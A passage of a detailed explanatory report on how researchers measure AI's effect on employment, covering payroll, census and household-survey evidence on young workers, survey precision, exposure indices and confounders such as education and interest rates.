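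Most of the people affected are those the firms would otherwise have hired, rather than workers who lost their jobs, so the firms' payrolls have no record of them. ADP's data cannot show whether they found work at a smaller firm outside the sample, took a different kind of job, stayed at college or became unemployed. The authors are particularly concerned about a shift to firms outside the sample, since ADP has few small clients and Americans have been starting new businesses at a high rate.

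### Government records on hiring

ADP's records cover only employers that chose to be its clients, so it helps to have records that do not depend on that choice. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used administrative data that link employers to their employees. These data group workers by industry and state instead of occupation, so Tucker ranked each combination, such as insurance in Ohio, by AI exposure.

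Hiring of people aged 22–24 fell sharply in the most exposed fifth of these combinations right after ChatGPT's release, and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, their employment in this group fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes most of the fall in employment to the fall in hiring. The pattern appeared in most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed group.

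By early 2025 the hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered, but Tucker traces this to the smaller number of young people employed there. The rate can therefore recover without the problem having passed. In the table of analysts, the hiring rate returns to 35% while the firm still hires four fewer people a year.

Tucker's results make it less likely that ADP's choice of clients produced the pattern, but they do not settle its cause. The speed of the fall is hard to explain by AI alone. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs* calls the timing surprising because AI models could do so little in 2022. Tucker also finds signs that some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

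### Where AI does the task and where it helps

Exposure scores do not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker's effort and AI that makes the worker more useful. The payroll study separates the two using the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks and sorts them by how people use the model. In automating uses, a person hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. In complementary uses, the person drafts something with Claude, asks it for an explanation or has it check finished work.

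A further set of estimates relates employment to each kind of use, holding the other kind and the overall amount of use constant. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 10% more in occupations whose share of automating use was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly how far a typical occupation is from the average. The difference was about 4% for those aged 26–30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but at ages 41–49 it was associated with about 2% more employment growth. Newer Claude records gave similar results.

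The authors suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer. Experienced workers also have unwritten knowledge from practice. To test this explanation, the authors had a language model score each ADP job title on both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on written knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on experience. The first result is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, so reliance on written knowledge may just be another way of describing graduate jobs.

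The automation results are the study's strongest evidence that AI plays a role, because a general hiring slump would not obviously vary with how people use Claude. This evidence is still indirect. The first set of usage records dates from early 2025, more than two years after employment of young workers began to diverge, and covers individual users of one company's model but not business customers. Chief executives, registered nurses and maintenance workers are among the occupations with the highest complementary share. They differ from accountants and receptionists, who rank high on automation, in many ways besides how people use Claude.

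### Base pay

In the payroll records, growth in base pay after inflation differed little between more and less exposed occupations at any age. One would expect weaker demand for a group of workers to hurt their pay as well as their employment.

If a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise, because the remaining employees have been there longer and earn more. The authors therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, and this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure.

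One likely reason is that employers rarely cut wages, even for new recruits, and find it easier to leave a job unfilled. Another is that AI may push pay in both directions, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more skill and fewer people can do it, which raises pay. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay falls.

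ADP's figures for base pay also omit bonuses, overtime, commission and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed. The study would therefore miss any cuts to them. Tucker did find that early-career earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, describes the findings as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI." The reasons for caution include that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that census data show a smaller gap than ADP's.

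### Software developers

An effect should be easiest to find in software development, since programming is one of the main uses of AI. In the dashboard's October 2026 update, employment since November 2022 had fallen substantially among developers aged 22–25, fallen modestly among those in their late twenties and early thirties, and grown among older developers. The pattern was similar for customer service representatives.

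If people aged 22–25 held a tenth of developer jobs and their number fell by a fifth, total developer employment would still rise as long as the number of older developers grew by more than 2.2%.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the household survey to measure total coder employment. They defined coders by how important programming is to an occupation, according to a Labor Department database. The group includes software developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators, and made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year from 2014 until ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

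Some of that slowdown came from the industries that employ coders. To remove this part, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of them in its workforce. Measured against this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since November 2022 than before. The gap appeared only in mid-2024, which fits the gradual spread of coding tools better than a sudden shock in 2022. The result is somewhat fragile, because about half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant when Crane and Soto made their group of coding occupations larger or smaller.

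Three percentage points a year for about three years, from a base of about 5.8 million, comes to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto do not interpret this as AI eliminating 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the people who would have held those jobs will have found work in other occupations, perhaps ones that now involve some coding, and the estimate does not count any jobs that cheaper software created elsewhere.

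They also used the ADP study's 2025 result to estimate national job losses. A 12% loss among two-fifths of the 22–25-year-olds in private employment would be about 475,000 jobs. Both estimates are crude, and adding them would count some jobs twice because many young coders belong to both groups. If all 475,000 people were looking for work, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher.

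ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, found that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that Crane and Soto report. The employer survey described in the previous section, in which developers gained jobs while programmers lost them, is more consistent with Crane and Soto, but these comparisons depend a good deal on who is counted as a developer.

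When AI makes developers faster, the number employers need depends, as it did for the translators, on how much more software customers order. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed to write a piece of software by 20%, and the price falls by the same proportion. If customers then order 30% more software, employers need 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as many developers, or 4% more. If customers order only 10% more, employers need 12% fewer. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that the history of software fits the first case, since better tools have brought lower prices, new products and more developers.

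Recent job advertisements give this view some support. Developer listings on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, were mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by early 2026, according to Crane and Soto. By July 2026 they had been growing faster than listings for other occupations for a year, SIEPR reports. But these totals combine junior and senior posts. If employers wanted more senior developers and fewer junior ones, listings would rise in the same way while the number of young developers fell, as it does in ADP's records.

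## What can household surveys detect, and what do they miss?

ADP's records end when someone leaves a client's payroll, and they omit graduates whom no client hired. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the unemployment rate, covers both groups and records occupations every month. But because its sample is limited, the changes economists look for as signs of AI are often smaller than its margin of error. This is partly why they have reached conflicting conclusions.

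### Sample size and response rates

The CPS sample has 60,000 eligible households, the same number as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). Over the past 15 years, the response rate has fallen from just over 90% to just under 70%. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

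A tenth of a percentage point of the labour force is about 171,000 people, or 49 respondents, so a few dozen answers can change the headline unemployment rate. Twenty years ago, a one-month change of 0.18 percentage points in that rate was statistically significant. BLS now needs two months of data to establish a change of that size.

Because of the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, the BLS cancelled the household survey's October release, which left a gap in every series built from it. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) reports that newly enrolled households have since responded at lower rates than earlier trends implied. This effect can last because interviewers contact each address for four months, stop for eight and return for another four. Households that joined in November 2025 stay in the sample until February 2027.

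Falling response rates make estimates noisier, and bias them if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. Studies by agency staff found only limited effects on the accuracy of the household data, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Even if the effect on national figures is limited, it could be larger for a small group, for instance if people move house after losing a job and stop answering. The BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households respond online from 2027, but officials told the GAO that tight funding may delay this.

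### Could the survey detect the loss of customer service jobs?

The BLS's survey of employers recorded a loss of 130,180 customer service jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The household survey's ability to detect that loss depends on how many customer service representatives it reaches. The occupation had about 2.73 million jobs in May 2024, so if each respondent represents 3,500 people, the survey reaches about 780 representatives a month.

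A count based on n respondents has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 3.6% for 780 people. A change between two months includes the error of both counts, so its standard error is √(2/n), or 5.1%. Statisticians commonly define the minimum detectable effect as about 2.8 standard errors, because an effect of that size has an 80% chance of producing a result that is significant at the usual 5% level.

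minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

The household survey can detect a loss of customer service representative jobs only if it reaches 14%, or about 390,000 jobs, which is three times the 4.8% loss that employers reported. Detecting a loss of 4.8% would take about 6,800 respondents in the occupation, and so a national sample of more than half a million households.

The survey's estimates are much less precise for narrower groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the young workers the survey reaches each month in three occupations, and the next table shows the formula's results for those counts. The first row assumes a group of about 4 million workers, because Crane and Soto estimate that a 12% loss in that group would be 475,000 jobs.

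| Group | Respondents a month | Standard error of a change | Smallest loss the survey can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations | about 1,130 | 4% | 12% |
| Customer service representatives, all ages | about 780 | 5% | 14% |
| Customer service representatives aged 22–25 | 30–63 | 18–26% | 50–72% |
| Software developers aged 22–25 | 23–48 | 20–29% | 57–83% |
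| Home health aides aged 22–25 | 17–41 | 22–34% | 62–96% |

If employers laid off half of the country's young customer service staff, a comparison of two months of survey data might not show it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimates for young workers in single occupations often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next, about as much as the standard errors predict. Because of this noise, researchers combine occupations into groups by their exposure to AI. With a group of 4 million workers, they have some chance of detecting a fall like the 11% in ADP's records, but they can no longer tell which occupations lost the jobs.

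The formula is rough because it does not account for how the Census Bureau clusters households and weights their answers. It also does not account for the fact that half the addresses in any month were in the sample a year earlier, which makes annual comparisons somewhat more precise. When applied to the national unemployment rate as a check, the same method gives a monthly threshold of 0.21 points at the 90% confidence level that the BLS uses. This fits the bureau's statement that one month is no longer enough to establish a change of 0.18 points. The BLS has published exact standard errors for its own series since January 2026, as its *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* explains.

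Averaging over a year helps, but less than twelve separate samples would, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly. A year of interviews covers only about 3.4 times as many addresses as a single month. The minimum detectable loss for customer service representatives would be about 8% if repeat interviews added no information and about 4% if every month were a fresh sample. The reported loss of 4.8% is near the bottom of that range, so even a comparison of annual averages could easily miss it.

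### People without a previous occupation

The survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, according to BLS's *Technical Documentation*. Someone looking for a first job is therefore counted in the national unemployment rate but not in the rate for any occupation.

Suppose 1,000 accountants are employed and 40 former accountants are unemployed. The occupation's unemployment rate is 40 ÷ 1,040, or 3.8%. Each year 50 accountants retire, and firms hire 50 graduates to replace them. One year the firms hire nobody, so employment falls to 950 and the rate rises to 40 ÷ 990, or 4.0%. Even if all 50 graduates who expected those jobs are unemployed, none of them counts as an unemployed accountant. Counting them would raise the rate to 8.7%.

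About one unemployed person in nine was looking for a first job in October 2026, and the survey assigns these people no occupation. Others are counted under an occupation they didn't train for. If an accounting graduate works in a café for six months and then loses that job, the survey counts her as an unemployed food service worker. Payroll records suggest that employers have mainly cut hiring of beginners, so an occupation's unemployment rate leaves out many of the people such cuts would hurt.

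### Why studies of the same survey disagree

Three studies found little or no sign that AI has affected employment or unemployment. The Stanford brief from SIEPR divides workers into fifths by AI exposure and finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

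Economists at the Federal Reserve have found more evidence of an effect. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reports a larger rise for workers in highly exposed jobs where employers' adoption of AI is also high. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) finds both a large effect and a negligible one using the same survey.

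| Study | People compared | How it measures AI | Outcome and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEPR | Most and least exposed fifths, all ages | Exposure scores from 2021 | Unemployment since 2022 | Up 0.77 and 0.85 points |
| Yale Budget Lab | Workers by AI use | Measures of AI use | Employment and unemployment, October 2026 update | No connection |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 and two comparison groups | By occupation, in an additional test only | Unemployment, summer 2026 against four earlier summers | No significant rise |
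| Kaymak | Occupations with more and less exposure | Exposure of tasks to AI's capabilities | Unemployment since late 2022 | Larger rise in exposed occupations |
| Ahn and Carollo | Workers by exposure and adoption | Task ratings, and AI skills in job advertisements | Unemployment and job finding up to 2026 | Larger rise where both are high |
| Meng and Chen | Ages 22–25 against 30–49 | Task ratings and records of Claude use | Employment up to September 2026 | Relative fall of 12% or 2% |

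Random error alone could account for some of the disagreement. If the labour force is divided into five equal groups by AI exposure, each has about 34 million people, of whom the survey reaches about 9,800 a month. At 4% unemployment, the standard error of a group's unemployment rate is 0.2 percentage points. Comparing how far two groups' rates have moved combines four such estimates, which doubles the error to 0.4 points. Quarterly figures like SIEPR's are more precise, but the smallest gap they could reliably detect is still between 0.6 and 0.9 points. AI could therefore have put 200,000 people in the most exposed group out of work without the comparison reliably detecting it. The brief's result is good evidence against mass unemployment among exposed workers, but it is also consistent with a gap of a few tenths of a point.

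SIEPR measures exposure with scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Ahn and Carollo, like the payroll study, use the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. As Meng and Chen explain, those scores give a task full weight if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software. In a 2026 report that SIEPR cites in support of its conclusion, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory count such a task only if people also use Claude for it at work often enough. They give it full weight when Claude does the whole task and half weight when Claude helps. A job that ranks high on the Eloundou scores can therefore rank low on this measure if people rarely use Claude for its tasks.

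The choice of exposure measure probably matters less than this variety suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their payroll analysis with five other measures and each time found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10% to 13%. The payroll results should have varied more if the ranking of occupations were the main source of disagreement.

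The Stanford brief pools all ages, while the payroll records show a clear gap only among workers aged 22–25, who make up about 7% of ADP's sample. If AI raised unemployment by 3 percentage points in that age group and had no effect on other workers, the rate for all ages would rise by about 0.2 points, far too little for the survey to detect in one exposure group. Kaymak's finding of a larger rise among young workers fits this explanation.

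**Job finding.** A group's unemployment rate depends on how often its members lose their jobs and how quickly they find new ones. If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed find work, the rate settles at about s ÷ (s + f). With s at 1% and f at 25%, it is 3.8%. If f falls to 20%, the unemployment rate rises to 4.8%, even though workers lose their jobs just as often as before.

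Kaymak, like Ahn and Carollo, traces the larger rise in unemployment in exposed occupations to slower job finding, and neither paper finds that exposed workers are losing jobs noticeably faster. This agrees with the payroll and census records, in which hiring fell and departures did not rise. Exposed workers already had lower unemployment because they lose their jobs less often, so an equal rise in percentage points is a larger proportional change for them. If one group's unemployment rate goes from 2.5% to 3.3% and another's goes from 5.0% to 5.8%, both rise by 0.8 points, but the first rate has grown by about a third and the second by about a sixth.

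Job finding has also slowed in less exposed occupations. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that the job-finding rate fell more in highly exposed occupations, and that people with stable work histories had the largest declines. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the national decline since mid-2023. Highly exposed workers with stable histories had the steepest fall, but they are too few to explain the national figure. The national rate therefore understates the slowdown in exposed occupations.

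Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains after removing the ups and downs of the business cycle, by about 0.2 percentage points, or about 340,000 people. They consider the figure quite uncertain, and they also see signs that job finding has recently begun to recover among the workers most affected.

**New graduates.** Fairlie and Wu avoid the problem of missing occupations because they select people by age and degree instead of last job. They studied 22–25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. June, July and August matter most for this group, since its unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. In the summer of 2026, the group's unemployment followed the usual seasonal pattern and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young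 people without degrees.

They also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not searched for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was again not significant.

This is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI has done graduates no harm. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four summers, three of which came after ChatGPT's release. If employers had already cut back on beginners by 2023 or 2024, the baseline would already include the damage. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to New York Fed figures quoted by SIEPR. Both results can be right if the rate rose earlier and then stopped rising.

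Sample size limits this study too. If about three million recent graduates are in the labour force, the survey reaches roughly 860 of them a month. At a summer unemployment rate of about 7%, it could reliably detect only a rise of around two percentage points or more above the average of the four earlier summers. It could therefore miss an increase as large as the one the New York Fed reported.

Survey estimates can depend on the unit of analysis. When Meng and Chen compared national totals, they found that young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to other jobs and to older workers. The number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed, so nearly all of the relative fall came from growth in the comparison groups. When they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the estimated fall shrank to 2% and could easily have been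 due to chance.

With equal weighting, a handful of young paralegals in a small state count as much as all the young customer service staff in Texas. It also leaves out any combination in which the survey found no workers, so a group is no longer counted if it shrinks until nobody in the sample belongs to it. The national totals seem the better guide to how many jobs have been lost, but the estimate changes too much with the method to be firm evidence for an effect of any particular size.

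### Payroll records against the American Community Survey

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey (ACS) contacts about 3.5 million addresses a year, enough to study young workers by occupation, though its results arrive much later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check ADP's figures for 2022 to 2024. They subtracted employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the least exposed fifth of occupations from growth in the most exposed fifth. The difference was −13.2 percentage points in ADP's records and −2.2 points in the ACS. The ACS estimate's 95% confidence interval, −5.5 to +1.1, includes zero but not ADP's figure.

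ADP's sample contains only full-time employees, but restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees barely changed its gap, which became −1.9 points. Comparing sectors was more informative.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap in ADP, points | Gap in ACS, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
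| Goods production | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) |

The ACS and payroll data nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, where one would most expect AI to affect office work. This supports the payroll finding in those sectors, although the ACS interval is wide enough to include a gap a third as large.

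ADP has too many young workers in those sectors, but this explains little of the overall difference. The average of ADP's five gaps is −12.6 points when weighted by its own shares and −10.9 when weighted by the ACS's. About two-thirds of what remains comes from education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew much faster than unexposed ones in the ACS. ADP's clients may not represent schools, hospitals and government offices well, or the ACS figures for that sector may be wrong.

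A change in survey weights gives some reason to suspect the ACS figures. Each respondent's weight is the number of people she represents, and statisticians adjust the weights so that the total matches an official population estimate. For 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates international migration, which altered the weights substantially. Average weights fell most for young people in less exposed occupations, who are more likely to live in a home that someone else owns or rents. If a group's average weight falls by 5%, its estimated employment falls by 5% even if the same number of workers respond. The new weights therefore held down measured growth in the least exposed occupations and made the gap look smaller.

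The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across these years instead of totals, but the payroll study's main outcome is a change in totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the ACS gap widened from −1.9 to −4.2 points among full-time employees and shrank from +24.5 to +11.2 in education, health and public administration. Unweighted counts are imperfect too, because they change whenever response rates do. The weights seem to explain only about 2 of the 11 points that separate the ACS from the payroll data.

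The remaining 9 points matter for anyone using ADP's percentages to estimate how many jobs were lost nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their gap to the whole economy, since young people may have moved to employers outside ADP's sample.

The yearly update to population estimates causes a similar problem in the CPS. In January 2026 it lowered measured employment by 1.4 million, or nearly 1%, without anyone losing a job, according to BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. Studies that compare the number of workers in an occupation before and after that month have to correct for the break. Unemployment rates are much less sensitive to it.

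### Three years of answers in one estimate

The BLS's occupation survey, which recorded the loss of customer service jobs, has a much larger sample but a different weakness. It covers about 830 occupations in hundreds of local areas, and a single year's responses would provide almost no data for many of those combinations. The BLS therefore pools three years of answers, collected in six half-yearly batches, which also spares large employers from reporting every year. It then scales the results to the current number of jobs in each industry.

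The estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 share four of their six batches. The change between them comes from replacing the batches of November 2021 and May 2022 with those of November 2024 and May 2025. If all six batches counted equally, the measured one-year change would be a third of the three-year change. A 4.8% annual fall in customer service jobs would then mean that employment had dropped by about 14% between 2021–22 and 2024–25, but these two estimates would not show when most of the loss occurred.

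Pooling also delays sudden losses. Suppose employers cut an occupation by 12% in the summer of 2024 and then leave it alone.

| Estimate for | Actual employment | Employment in the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| May 2025 | 88 | 96 |
| May 2026 | 88 | 92 |
| May 2027 | 88 | 88 |

In the first year, the published loss is a third of the real one. Published employment then keeps falling for two more years, although the occupation has stopped shrinking. The BLS's actual method is more elaborate, so the real delay may differ. It uses a statistical model to fill in workplaces missing from the latest batches with answers from similar ones, but the model still relies on old answers about which workers an employer has.

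The pooling affects any comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The May 2025 estimate still includes answers about staffing in mid-November 2022. The May 2026 estimate, which the BLS would normally publish in 2027, will be the first May estimate based only on answers about staffing after the release.

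## How can AI's effect be separated from other causes?

Payroll records show that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind, but not how much of the gap AI caused. To work that out, researchers have to estimate what employment would have been without AI. Most use occupations that AI can do little to change as the comparison group, and a smaller number use firms that have not adopted AI. In both cases, the comparison group differs from the other group in more than its use of AI.

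### How researchers score exposure

The ADP study uses scores that Eloundou and colleagues built from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Each task scores 1, 0.5 or 0 under the full and half weights described earlier, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

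Suppose a claims clerk has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting letters. It could do the same for four more only with software that connects it to the insurer's records. The last two, such as calming an angry customer, would take as long as before. The clerk's score is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

Felten, Raj and Seamans built their 2021 index from abilities instead of tasks. They asked people how closely ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, relate to 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the abilities most closely related to AI.

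Usage scores are based on what people do with a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how heavily each occupation uses Claude by dividing the occupation's share of all conversations in the Anthropic Economic Index by its number of workers. They use the same records to separate automating use from complementary use.

The same clerk can rank very differently on such a measure. Suppose clerks hand one of the eight exposed tasks over to Claude, get its help with another and never use it for the other six. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task handed over as 1 and a task done with help as 0.5. Ignoring how long each task takes, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.15 instead of 0.6. A review by the Washington think tank Brookings notes that several real clerical jobs rank high on exposure and low on current use, and the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports the same of managers.

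Computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one index and the 88th on another, according to a Yale Budget Lab comparison cited in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). That is a difference of about 90 places in a list of about 800 occupations. Both ranks are in the top fifth, which helps explain why studies that group occupations into fifths get similar results with different indices. An occupation near the edge of a fifth, or one like the clerk's, could fall in different fifths on different indices.

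Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington, notes that the scores also depend on how researchers divide jobs into tasks and on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. Because researchers score occupations, two insurers with the same mix of occupations get identical scores even if only one has bought AI.

### The before-and-after comparison

The usual design, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in less exposed occupations from the change in exposed ones:

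estimated effect = (exposed jobs after ÷ exposed jobs before) − (less exposed jobs after ÷ less exposed jobs before)

"Before" usually means before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. For young workers in ADP's records, the two ratios are about 0.89 and 1.10, so the estimate is −0.21, or −21 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that changed both groups by the same amount. The remainder measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't test this assumption for the years after 2022, because they can't observe those years without AI, so they check whether the groups grew at similar rates in earlier years.

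Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's records to trace the employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, back to 2018. This relative employment rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, probably because office staff could keep working through the pandemic. It has since fallen about 30 points. By November 2022 it was roughly back at its 2018–19 level, and it is now about 17 points below that, so the decline is more than a reversal of the pandemic gain.

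The authors argue that the end of a temporary boom should bring a group back to where it started and no further. This is reasonable, but the speed of the decline weakens the argument. The most exposed fifth lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release, about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the next 43 months, about 0.40 a month. If the earlier decline had continued at the same rate, the loss over those 43 months, to June 2026, would have been about 19 points, slightly more than the actual one. AI could therefore account for up to 17 points if the pandemic's effects ended in November 2022, but for none if other forces would have continued the decline at the same rate.

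Older workers show no comparable gap, so a force that shrinks whole occupations would not fit. A general hiring slowdown might, because most older workers already have jobs. Exposed jobs also require degrees more often, so more of their recruits start work at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit that age group harder in those jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and another among 18–21-year-olds, where this difference in starting age matters less.

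To test other explanations, they compared occupations that were similar in another respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The next table shows the gap for 22–25-year-olds between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
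|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether people could do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

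Only the share of workers with a degree makes much difference.

### Education as a confounder or as the channel

A confounder is a factor that is correlated with AI exposure and affects employment independently of AI. Education could be one, because the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. If employers find recent graduates less well prepared, they may hire fewer of them for accounting jobs whether or not AI can do the work. In that case the control correctly removes a loss that AI did not cause, and 9 points is the better estimate.

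Education could also be part of how AI causes job losses. If language models are best at what people learn from textbooks, an occupation's share of graduates also measures its exposure to AI, perhaps better than the ratings of its tasks do. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would then remove much of the effect that the researchers want to measure, and 18 points would be the better estimate.

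The control also makes the estimate less precise. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few unexposed occupations to compare with law or accounting. With the control, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19.5 to +1.3 points, which includes both zero and the estimate without the control.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by the share of workers with degrees. Where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference, which suggests a general slump in graduate hiring. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment among people up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, a difference that disrupted university courses can hardly explain.

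Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, offer some evidence against the idea that AI hurt graduates by making their education less valuable. They used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. If the idea were right, graduates with more of this coursework should have done worse after 2022, but they found work slightly sooner, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned slightly more. These differences are tiny, at a few hundredths of a standard deviation or less. The syllabuses also end in 2017, and students choose their own courses.

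The true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates. It could also be below 9 points, because controlling for degrees removes only causes that vary with the share of graduates.

### Interest rates and the early start

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand. A 2026 study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which Brookings summarises, found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that the fall began before ChatGPT came out. They argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI.

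Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates than unexposed ones such as construction. Controlling for this sensitivity therefore barely changes their estimate. But the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect their effects on goods production, so they could easily miss a software company that stopped hiring when its investors became cautious. A stronger reply is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

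Frank and colleagues found the same early start in unemployment insurance records. They estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits by dividing the group's claimants by its employment. Workers in groups highly exposed to AI, such as computing, are normally 20% to 80% less likely to be claiming than workers in the least exposed groups, such as construction. That gap shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The chance of claiming in the most exposed groups stopped rising soon after ChatGPT's release.

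When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model, they found a large rise in unemployment risk among workers exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, they found no significant rise associated with the release. This shows that a study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI can easily pick up the effects of something else. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because the whole country has one policy rate, which rose steeply once during these years. Such a model can therefore attribute the effects of other changes in 2022 to interest rates.

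A tax rule that took effect that year also made firms deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computing occupations, the payroll gap hardly changes, and when they leave out technology firms, it shrinks only slightly. Neither the tax rule nor the end of the technology hiring boom can therefore account for most of the gap.

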